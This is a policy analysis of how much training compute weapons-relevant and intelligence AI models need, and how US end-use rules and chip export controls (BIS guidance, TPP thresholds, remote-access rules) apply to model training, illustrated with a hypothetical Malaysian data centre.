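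An intelligence service has good reason not to rent access to a foreign company's model, because the company could see its intercepts. Anthropic could reconstruct GTG-1002's campaign because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's servers. But a service can run an open-weight model on its own machines, with no outside connection and far fewer chips than training takes. If it wants the model to learn from secret files, it can use fine-tuning, as Norinco proposed.

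Suppliers can also refuse or withdraw their services. After OpenAI turned down Unit 8200's request, the army bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reports that Microsoft ended the unit's access to some of its technology in September 2025 over the mass surveillance of Palestinians. In early 2026 Anthropic declined to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary declared Anthropic's products a "supply chain risk", President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, and Anthropic went to court. Ellis said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI.

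Chinese officials have the same worry about American suppliers and speak of "algorithmic sovereignty". Researchers at a Chinese police university have warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. But Haver expects a model trained to follow party ideology to make analysis less objective.

A supplier cannot take back model weights that an intelligence service has already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones. China avoids that risk as long as its own companies can train competitive models. The case for controlling China's training capacity therefore rests mainly on those companies, and the PLA can download the same DeepSeek model as a hospital.

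## How much training capacity would such models need?

Chip controls can keep a dangerous model from a state only if training that model takes more computing power than the state could get despite the controls. The largest language models take hundreds of times as much computing power to train as the models most focused on biology, and developers need less of it every year to reach a given level of performance.

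### Estimates for individual models

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so figures for recent American models are rough estimates. Others calculate them either by assuming six operations per weight for each token of training data or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

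Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a database of such estimates. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that training xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, took about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is about six times the threshold at which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers of biological models to report to the government.

| Model | What it handles | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of estimate |
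|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2020) | Protein shapes | 10²⁰ | Pilz and colleagues, 2023 |
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | Proteins | 6 × 10²³ | Hooker, 2024 |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Its developers, 2024 |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | Genomes | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Formula: 40 billion weights, 9.3 trillion letters of DNA |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | General language | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Formula: 37 billion weights in use at a time, 14.8 trillion fragments |
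| GPT-4 (2023) | General language | 2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's database |
| Grok 4 (2025) | General language | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's database |

Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 230 times as much computation as training Evo 2 and more than 450 times as much as training ESM3. At the assumed speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip, a thousand chips could train Evo 2 in about two months, and one chip could train the first AlphaFold in about three days. Researchers used models from the Evo family to design working bacteriophages, so a state would not need a frontier-sized cluster to do similar work.

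Building a specialised biological model would also require suitable data. Heim and Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that data quality matters much more to the capabilities of these models than to those of general models. A government laboratory with its own pathogen data could therefore have an advantage that chip controls don't affect.

The premise holds better for general language models. The original GPT-4 made little measurable difference in the early biology studies, and the models that worry Anthropic came three years later. But DeepSeek-V3 outscored the original GPT-4 on common benchmarks 21 months later, with about a sixth of the compute. Even if it had only matched GPT-4, the compute needed to reach those scores would have fallen almost threefold a year.

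### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call this fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance a gain in algorithmic efficiency, although some of it comes from better training data. Estimates of the gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only the initial training, or pre-training. The method starts from a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of weights and the amount of data. It then treats a later model as if it had more of both than it really has:

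effective weights = actual weights × e^(rate × years since the reference year)

The same adjustment applies to the data, and the researchers choose the rates that best fit the models' recorded errors. This method assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Without that assumption, one critic argues, growth could be up to nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But other estimates are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a separate calculation of around 3 for open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

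Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining results from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained in a uniform way, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

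This result depends heavily on k. If extra compute helps only a little, better methods must account for more of the progress. One family gives a rate of 4 times a year and another gives 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the family with the highest rate but had no strong reason to leave it out.

The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper takes a series of capability levels and tracks how fast the least compute used to reach each one fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave about 60. But the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000, and were often based on only a handful of models.

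A critic in the discussion of the full post objected that some companies had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so whoever matches them next looks very efficient. Leaving out two such models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. MIRI's post gives an overall expectation of 20 for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

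MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how little training compute a follower needs to reproduce what a leader has already done. This includes the benefit of learning from the leader's model, which Ho and colleagues tried to exclude. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for proliferation because a weapons programme would not need to be the first to have a capability.

Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency improves tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times, but it doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency, yet their designs are fairly similar. Better data probably accounts for much of the gain. Some methods also help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the design behind today's language models was about 6 times as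 efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues, a state with a small cluster would benefit less from the same published methods than a company with a large one.

Suppose that a capability costs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. This is how much it would cost later, with the number of chips needed to finish in 100 days at the speed assumed above:

| | Efficiency gain of 3 times a year | Efficiency gain of 6 times a year |
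|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP (29,000 chips) | 10²⁶ FLOP (29,000 chips) |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (3,200 chips) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (800 chips) |
| After four years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (360 chips) | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP (22 chips) |

A government could obtain 22 chips under any export rules, and smugglers could probably supply 360. If the requirement fell 60-fold each year, it would reach 22 chips in about 21 months. But all these rates come from general benchmarks or from models' errors in predicting text. Developers often tune their models to benchmarks, and the computing needed for a given level of skill at weapons work may fall more slowly.

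The table also leaves out faster chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, or about sevenfold in four years. A state under export controls may not get the new chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that changes to the US rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If a follower had the same number of chips but weaker ones, efficiency gains of 3 times a year could make up for the larger gap in almost three years and the smaller gap in about 14 months. With gains of 6 times a year, it would need 21 months for the larger gap and 8 to 9 months for the smaller.

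### Fine-tuning, distillation and longer reasoning

A state can also start from a model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to Heim and Koessler, and the most they had seen for a large model was about 14%. One percent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The sixteen H100 chips that a Chinese military unit requested in 2025 could perform that many operations in two months. Improvements after pre-training, including fine-tuning and the use of software tools, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

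In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from and took about 3% of the compute to train. That figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute needed to train the stronger model first. Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a developer reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but not go beyond them.

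A company in China can distil an American model by sending it questions over the internet and collecting the answers, without importing any chips. Epoch AI suggests that heavy distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months and with less training compute, but it does not claim to know how much distillation took place. If distillation matters this much, the companies that sell access to models have to help keep capabilities from spreading.

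Developers can also get better results from a trained model by using more compute at inference. The model may write out long reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained with less compute as powerful as one trained with more. The gains level off, however, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it without a lot of further research.

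This method requires computing power for every question. A weapons laboratory with a few hundred difficult problems could use a large amount on each, but an intelligence service with millions of intercepted calls could not.

### What open-weight models give a state that trains nothing

The simplest way to avoid training a model is to download one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

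Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure quoted in the discussion of MIRI's post. 1,100 chips would take 100 days to do this much computation. A state that downloads the weights doesn't need to do any of this training, and it can download the next version when DeepSeek publishes it.

A delay of a few months matters much less to a nuclear or biological weapons programme that lasts for years than it does in cyber operations, where defenders can use the time to find and repair weaknesses. So if the dangerous capability is general knowledge and problem-solving, and developers in other countries keep publishing their models, controls on Iran's or North Korea's own training capacity would delay those states only slightly.

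Controls on Chinese companies could still affect Iran, since a Chinese company with fewer chips would have weaker models to publish. The lag between open models and the leading ones is an average across tests, so an open model can be close behind in programming and much further behind in virology, especially if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. A state could restore some of that knowledge by fine-tuning, but it would need the data and people able to judge the results.

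### Why the largest developers still get there first

Pilz and colleagues accept that capabilities become cheaper but argue that developers with the most compute keep their lead. They distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The "access effect" lets more people train a model of a given quality. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" lets everyone train a better model for the same money, including the companies that were already ahead.

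The largest developers would therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first and have some time before others could reproduce it. They could use that time to warn governments and build defences, for instance by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues add that these companies have increased their spending faster than others and now publish fewer of their methods, which widens the gap. On this view, controls on training capacity are useful even if they only delay others, provided that someone uses the delay to prepare.

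The argument works best where two sides compete directly, as in cyber operations. A weapons programme that wants a known pathogen needs only a good enough model, which remains just as useful when someone else has a better one. Pilz and colleagues recognise this problem for biology, writing that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also concede that a company's lead does not protect anyone if the company publishes its best model's weights or a foreign service steals them.

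Owners of large clusters can also run more copies of a model, which matters more for some jobs than others. Reading the 100 billion words that Unit 8200 reportedly collected would take a model with 70 billion weights about 2 × 10²² operations, assuming one and a half fragments per word. Sixteen chips could do that in less than six weeks if they sustained the speed assumed for training. Thousands of AI agents that each reason for hours about a different network would need far more computing power, so restrictions on chips limit that kind of use even when the model is free.

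A developer that wants to stay near the frontier also needs compute for research. A method that works in a small model often fails in a large one, so the developer has to run compute-intensive experiments before the final training run. The estimates in the first table cover only the final run. Repeating the training of DeepSeek's V3 with the method already known would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but finding that method took more compute. Chip controls can slow this research, although other developers can copy the results once a company publishes them.

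### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

Hooker argues that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best score of models with 13 billion weights or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion and, by the usual formula, took about five times as much computation to train. The gap in computation is smaller than the 22-fold gap in size because Meta trained Llama 3 on much more text.

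Hooker also points out that two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. The executive order's threshold for biology applied to models trained primarily on biological sequences. A developer could keep such data below half of the total and be subject instead to the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Hooker notes that governments never justified the numbers they chose for these thresholds.

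Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts a model's errors fairly well, but those errors predict its capabilities less well. The danger also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. They still defend compute as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its data. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold would normally make the model worse. A threshold also exempts small developers, since a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in chip rental alone on their optimistic assumptions.

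In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a model that crosses the threshold is reported to the regulator, and tests of its actual capabilities then determine which safeguards it needs. They object that Hooker overlooks this limited purpose. Hooker prefers a threshold that moves each year with the range of new models, combined with an index of several other measures. The two positions are closer than the wording suggests, because Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures.

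Regulators will have to revisit any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler think regulators might have to lower a threshold because developers will need less compute to reach the same capability, or raise it if experience shows that models above it are harmless.

Their defence only partly covers export controls. They argue that a crude metric should trigger light requirements that a regulator can later lift, such as reporting and testing. Refusing to export chips is much more restrictive, and the regulator has no model to test at that stage. They allow stricter rules based on compute alone if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies. That supports controls on the largest clusters more than controls on small orders. They are unsure that a compute threshold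 makes sense for specialised biological tools, since so many organisations could afford to train them.

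## How do end-use rules reach the training of a model?

Under the end-use rules, an exporter needs a licence because of what it knows about the buyer's plans, regardless of how much compute the training uses. The rules can therefore apply to a small protein model and not to a language model a hundred times its size. BIS did not amend these rules when it applied them to AI training in May 2025. BIS (2025) called its policy statement "an update to previous advisory opinions" and described activities that "may" need a licence under the existing sections on WMD and military intelligence.

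### Exports, transfers and support

BIS named three activities:

- exporting advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to any party, such as a foreign cloud provider, with knowledge that the provider will use them to train AI models for or on behalf of parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau;
- transferring such chips within a foreign country, when a cloud provider or someone else there already has them, with knowledge that the recipient will use them for such training;
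- providing "support", or performing any contract, service or employment, as a "US person", with knowledge that this will serve or may assist such training.

The rule on exports applies regardless of the cloud provider's nationality. It covers a provider owned and run by Malaysians if that provider trains a model for a company headquartered in Shanghai. Hughes Hubbard advised clients to read "for or on behalf of" as "directly or indirectly", which would include a Shanghai company that orders the training through a subsidiary in Singapore.

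The clause on transfers covers a change of use or user even if the chips never leave the building, but it is hard to apply to cloud computing. BIS wrote of a "transferee" who will use the chips, and a customer who rents computing time never receives any. BIS had also advised earlier that renting out computing capacity is outside the EAR. So in 2025 an operator could argue that it had transferred nothing. BIS rejected this argument in its remote-access rule of November 2026, writing, as WilmerHale reports, that a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use is itself a transfer.

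The clause on support rests on section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what "US persons" do as well as what they ship. A US person is a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organised under US law, including its foreign branches, or anyone in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced such restrictions in 1991 for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, according to the history it gave in July 2024. It extended them to military intelligence in January 2021.

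The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* defines support to include any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" a forbidden end use, such as financing, servicing or negotiating. Support also includes moving foreign goods that are not subject to the EAR. An American who repairs a cluster built entirely from foreign parts can therefore break the rule even though nobody has exported anything from the United States. BIS denies a licence if the support would make a material contribution to WMD work, and it reviews applications involving military intelligence with a presumption of denial.

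### What does a company have to know?

A company that wants to comply needs to know which facts trigger the licence requirement. BIS described them in several ways on the same day, in the policy statement and in a longer companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

| Passage | Required link between the model and a forbidden use |
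|---|---|
| Opening of the policy statement | The company knows that the model "will be used" for a WMD or military-intelligence end use or user |
| The three activities | None, only training for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau |
| Warning about the Entity List | The model "could support" such an end use |
| Due-diligence advice in the guidance | The training "may support" such an end use |
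| Attestation suggested for cloud providers | None, since the provider confirms that it offers no access for training on behalf of such parties |

On a narrow reading, the opening governs the three activities, so a company needs a licence only if it knows both that the training is for, say, a Chinese party and that the model will serve a forbidden use. On a broad reading, BIS has already determined that such training could enable forbidden uses, so the company needs a licence if it knows that the customer is Chinese.

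The narrow reading is stronger in law. The sections on WMD and military intelligence require knowledge of the end use, and BIS cannot remove that requirement with a policy statement. It could have done so by formal notice, as it did in section 744.6 for Americans' work on advanced chip production in China, when it gave notice that such work "could involve" support for WMD. As of August 2026, that section contained no such notice for AI training.

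But the narrow reading makes listing the three activities almost redundant, because anyone who knows that a model will help design a nuclear warhead for China would need a licence even if BIS had never mentioned AI.

Law firms described the new controls to their clients differently. National Law Review's *BIS Issues Four Key Updates on Advanced Computing and AI Export Controls* (2025) describes "new end-use controls targeting the training of large AI models", although BIS gave no minimum size. Crowell & Moring thought that BIS was emphasising end-use controls, and gave two readings of them in one alert. Its list of the new documents mentions only knowledge that the model will be used for companies from China and other embargoed countries, while its detailed account adds the WMD or military-intelligence use.

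The law firm Akin took a middle position in an article on Mondaq. It noted that BIS does not treat training for Chinese companies as a violation in itself, but thought such a customer is now a red flag, a warning sign that an exporter has to investigate. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* lays this out as a procedure. The exporter finds out whether anyone will use the chips to train models for a customer from a D:5 country. If so, it assesses whether it has knowledge of a forbidden use, given the red flag. Morrison Foerster notes that the documents are not regulations, but thinks ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case.

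The red-flag reading seems the best of these because it fits the text of the regulations and still gives the three activities a role. However, BIS did not say how much evidence of a harmless purpose would resolve the red flag.

### Entity Listing without a violation

BIS also warned that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List for training models that could support WMD or military-intelligence end uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) describes the warning the same way. Crowell & Moring compares it to a "secondary sanction", which penalises foreigners for dealings outside direct US jurisdiction.

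For many data centres, being listed by BIS is probably a more serious threat than a fine. BIS has to show what a company knew to penalise it for breaking these end-use rules, but to list the company it needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American security or foreign-policy interests. A listed operator could no longer buy American chips or replacement parts without a licence, which BIS would often refuse.

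### An example: a data centre in Malaysia

Suppose that in June 2025 an American server maker sells 3,000 H100 chips to a Malaysian-owned data-centre operator in Johor. In December the operator rents a third of them to an AI company headquartered in Shanghai. An American engineer who works for the operator keeps the cluster running.

It matters who owns the chips. If the Shanghai company had bought them, even through a Malaysian subsidiary, the server maker would have needed a licence whatever their purpose. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026. Here the operator owns the chips, and in 2025 BIS was not enforcing any requirement for a licence simply because chips were going to Malaysia. The end use therefore decides who needs a licence:

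1. The server maker has to consider in June who will use the chips. If the operator confirms that it has no Chinese customers, and nothing suggests otherwise, the server maker can ship without a licence. If the operator mentions the Shanghai company, the server maker has to ask what the model is for, and needs a licence if it is aware of a high probability that the model will serve a forbidden use.
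2. The operator may need a licence in December, when the use of the chips changes. It is a Malaysian company, but the chips are still subject to the EAR. The server maker is not responsible for a change that it had no reason to expect in June.
3. The engineer needs a licence if she knows that her work may assist a forbidden end use. If she replaces faulty power supplies and has no idea what the customer is training, she probably lacks that knowledge, unless she has deliberately avoided finding out.
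4. The Shanghai company exports nothing and holds no chips, so it does not need a licence to rent them. It does risk a place on the Entity List, and any Americans on its staff are in the same position as the engineer.

If the Shanghai company trains a recommender that ranks products for an online shop, the model has no plausible connection with a weapon or an intelligence unit. Nobody needs a licence on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading the server maker, the operator and the engineer would all need one if they knew the customer was Chinese.

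A protein model is harder to judge. The customer probably wants it for developing medicines, but the same model might help someone redesign a toxin. That possibility alone does not amount to knowledge, but it would be different if the customer asked for help with a collection of toxin data, refused to explain why, and had the invoices sent to a military institute. The rule on biological weapons applies worldwide, so in principle the operator would have to draw the same conclusion about a customer from Switzerland.

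Whether the military-intelligence rule applies to training a satellite-image model depends mainly on who will use the model. A company could train a model to count parked lorries for insurers and sell the same model to the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item intended "entirely or in part" for such a user, so also selling the model to insurers would not exempt the sale to the bureau. But the bureau would receive only the model, not the chips used to train it. The rule does not explicitly say that chips can be intended for a user who gets only the model, though BIS assumes so in its policy statement. If the buyer were an ordinary tank brigade, the rule would not apply.

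Since November 2026, a model's purpose has mattered less when a customer rents a thousand chips to train it. That number exceeds the limit in the new remote-access control, which depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing is involved. According to National Law Review, the control excludes commercial recommender systems.

### Red flags and the 10-megawatt line

In the companion guidance, BIS listed 11 red flags and seven checks that suppliers should make. Most of the red flags are signs that chips might be diverted. A customer might give a home address for a large order, have almost no online presence, or share an address with a party on a US restricted list. A data centre might be unable to confirm that it has the power and cooling for the servers it has ordered.

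A customer raises a red flag if it received no advanced chips before October 2022, or if it did but has received significantly more since then. In a fast-growing industry, most buyers will raise one of these two flags.

Only one of the 11 red flags directly concerns rented computing. It applies when the cloud provider does not or cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. None of the red flags concerns what a model is for. The supplier learns about that only through the checks, by comparing the order with the customer's line of business and obtaining a certificate that rules out WMD and military-intelligence uses. BIS also recommends site visits or independent auditors. An auditor can count servers and check the power supply, but this would reveal little about the purpose of a training run.

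BIS says that data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips "merit additional scrutiny" because they could provide a lot of computing for training. Ten megawatts is enough for about 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling, based on the power consumption Sastry and colleagues gave for a cluster of these chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could do the computation for GPT-4 in about ten weeks. But the thousand chips that could train the genome model Evo 2 in two months would need little more than one megawatt. The 10-megawatt threshold therefore makes more sense for large language models than for specialised biological ones.

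Suppliers do not break the law merely by failing to follow the guidance, but Crowell & Moring warns that BIS could treat such a failure as an aggravating factor in a later case.

### What happened to the 2024 proposals

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers before opening an account. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces much of the text. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The proposal would also have required reports on the training of large models that could help with cyberattacks.

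The proposed rule mainly targeted malicious cyber activity, although its definition of a powerful general model mentions making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier for non-experts. It would not have covered the Malaysian operator, because it applied only to American providers and foreign resellers of their services. AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and President Trump has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

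Some of the idea survived in a different form when BIS made customer checks a condition of certain chip licences in January 2026. The recipient must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed broader rules on forbidden users. For China, the general military rule would have covered every item subject to the EAR instead of a limited list of goods. The rule would also have applied to all D:5 countries and Macau. Americans would also have needed a licence to support foreign armed forces, military production and a wider range of intelligence agencies. In the Malaysian example, selling the satellite-image model to the tank brigade could then have required a licence.

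BIS also proposed excluding some activities from "support", such as administrative services. It wrote that it did not intend to restrict activities involving published software or fundamental research, so an American would not have needed a licence to put training code online for everyone.

Comments on the proposal closed in September 2024, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not adopted it. The August 2026 text of section 744.6 does not contain the changes, and the military rules were unchanged in the BIS overview as of September 2026. BIS had planned to use the number 744.24 for its section on intelligence agencies, but in November 2026 it gave that number to the remote-access control.

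### When nobody has decided what the model is for

The main weakness of applying end-use rules to training is that a company may start to train a general model before deciding who will use it, and may never find out who does if it publishes the weights. A factory that orders a pump, by contrast, usually knows what the pump is for.

The legal definition of knowledge, as quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, extends to a circumstance's "future occurrence". BIS (2004) proposed changing the definition, but the 1996 wording remains.

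American law has used the same high-probability standard since 1988 against companies that pay foreign bribes through agents. A company that pays an agent an enormous commission for no visible work cannot credibly say it suspected nothing. In such a case, somebody has planned the bribe, and there is evidence of it that the company could ignore. When a data centre rents out chips to train a new protein model, there may be no planned misuse to discover. The operator also normally sees how much computing the customer uses, but not the training data or the model.

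Knowledge also has to exist at the time of the export or transfer. If the Shanghai company trains a protein model for drug discovery and a weapons institute asks to use the model a year later, when the chips may be training something else, the server maker, the operator and the engineer have not broken these rules.

The high-probability standard could cover too much when applied to popular general models. Chinese military units have named DeepSeek's models in many tenders, so anyone who helps to train the next one could expect military intelligence to use it. BIS's May 2025 statement refers to knowledge that a model "will be used" in this way, which would suggest that the supplier needs a licence. But Section 744.22 covers items "intended" for such a user, and a developer that publishes a model for everyone may not intend it for military intelligence in particular. Suppliers might need a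 licence to help train almost any leading Chinese model under the first wording, but hardly any under the second.

Defenders of the rules can reply that the rules don't have to catch every case. They deter suppliers from helping a customer with an obvious weapons connection, and they make companies ask questions. BIS can also send an is-informed letter, regardless of what the supplier knows about the model. But BIS must first discover the risk itself, possibly before the customer has decided what to do with the model.

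No public penalty for training an AI model seems to be based on these provisions. Hughes Hubbard thought BIS issued the May 2025 documents to prepare for cases that rely on "high probability", but named no such case. The Cadence settlement two months later concerned chip-design tools. The alias in that case was much clearer evidence than BIS is likely to find when a data centre rents chips to a company that has not yet chosen its customers.

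## How do the rules on chips and data centres draw the line?

Under the end-use rules, a supplier has to find out what a model is for, which the customer may not have decided. For its controls on the chips themselves, BIS chose criteria that a supplier can look up or count: how powerful a chip is, where it is going, where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters and, since November 2026, how much computing a data centre rents out. BIS has redrawn this line several times:

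| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and supercomputer parts going to China |
| October 2023 | A new measure of chip power, and licences for Chinese companies' purchases anywhere in the world |
| January 2025 | Licences for advanced chips going to any country (never enforced) |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 |
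| May 2026 | Guidance that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need a licence |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

From October 2023, the rules for Chinese companies also apply to companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries.

### From the chip's destination to the buyer's headquarters

In October 2022 BIS put advanced AI chips and computers containing them on the Commerce Control List. It also began to require licences for items going to supercomputers in China and extended its jurisdiction to some foreign-made goods, according to Converge Digest's *Summary of New US Multilateral Controls*.

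A chip needed a licence if it passed both a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips and a score of 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. For supercomputers, the limit was 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within about 1,200 cubic metres. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit limit, which is more relevant to simulating weapons.

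Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower connection to other chips. It could calculate just as fast but stayed below the first limit. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed as a criterion, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains, and based the control on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

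A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the formula includes a factor of two. Nvidia's figure for the H100, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, already counts both operations, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

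BIS kept the limit at 4,800, which both the A100 and the A800 exceed. It also added a test for smaller chips with high computing power for their area, since a buyer could otherwise combine several of them to replace a large one.

The other change in October 2023 was to require a licence for sales of advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the 2022 rule, a supplier needed a licence to send these chips to a company in Shanghai, but the company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy them freely. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* presents the package as a response to China's "military modernization", but the headquarters test applies whether or not the buyer has any connection to the armed forces.

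### Worldwide licensing and the H200

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide but allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. It had generally presumed that it would refuse a licence for any chip above the limit, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is too powerful to qualify.

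An applicant has to meet several conditions, which BIS set out in the rule:

- sales to China do not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there;
- the sale does not violate the end-use rules, and the buyer and the purpose are not military;
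- the buyer screens its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely;
- each shipment undergoes testing in the United States before export.

The volume cap depends on American demand rather than on how much computing a dangerous model would need. If Nvidia shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, up to 50,000 could go to China. About 29,000 of them could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than enough to train a model like GPT-4. To keep such models out of military hands, BIS therefore relies on the buyer's identity and assurances. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that a seller cannot tell civil from military users in China.

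The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten the paragraph of the EAR on licences for advanced chips, and after BIS decided not to enforce the rule, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS explained in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that it was still enforcing the licence requirement for chips meant for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or for their subsidiaries, but not for other chips. An exporter therefore still needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

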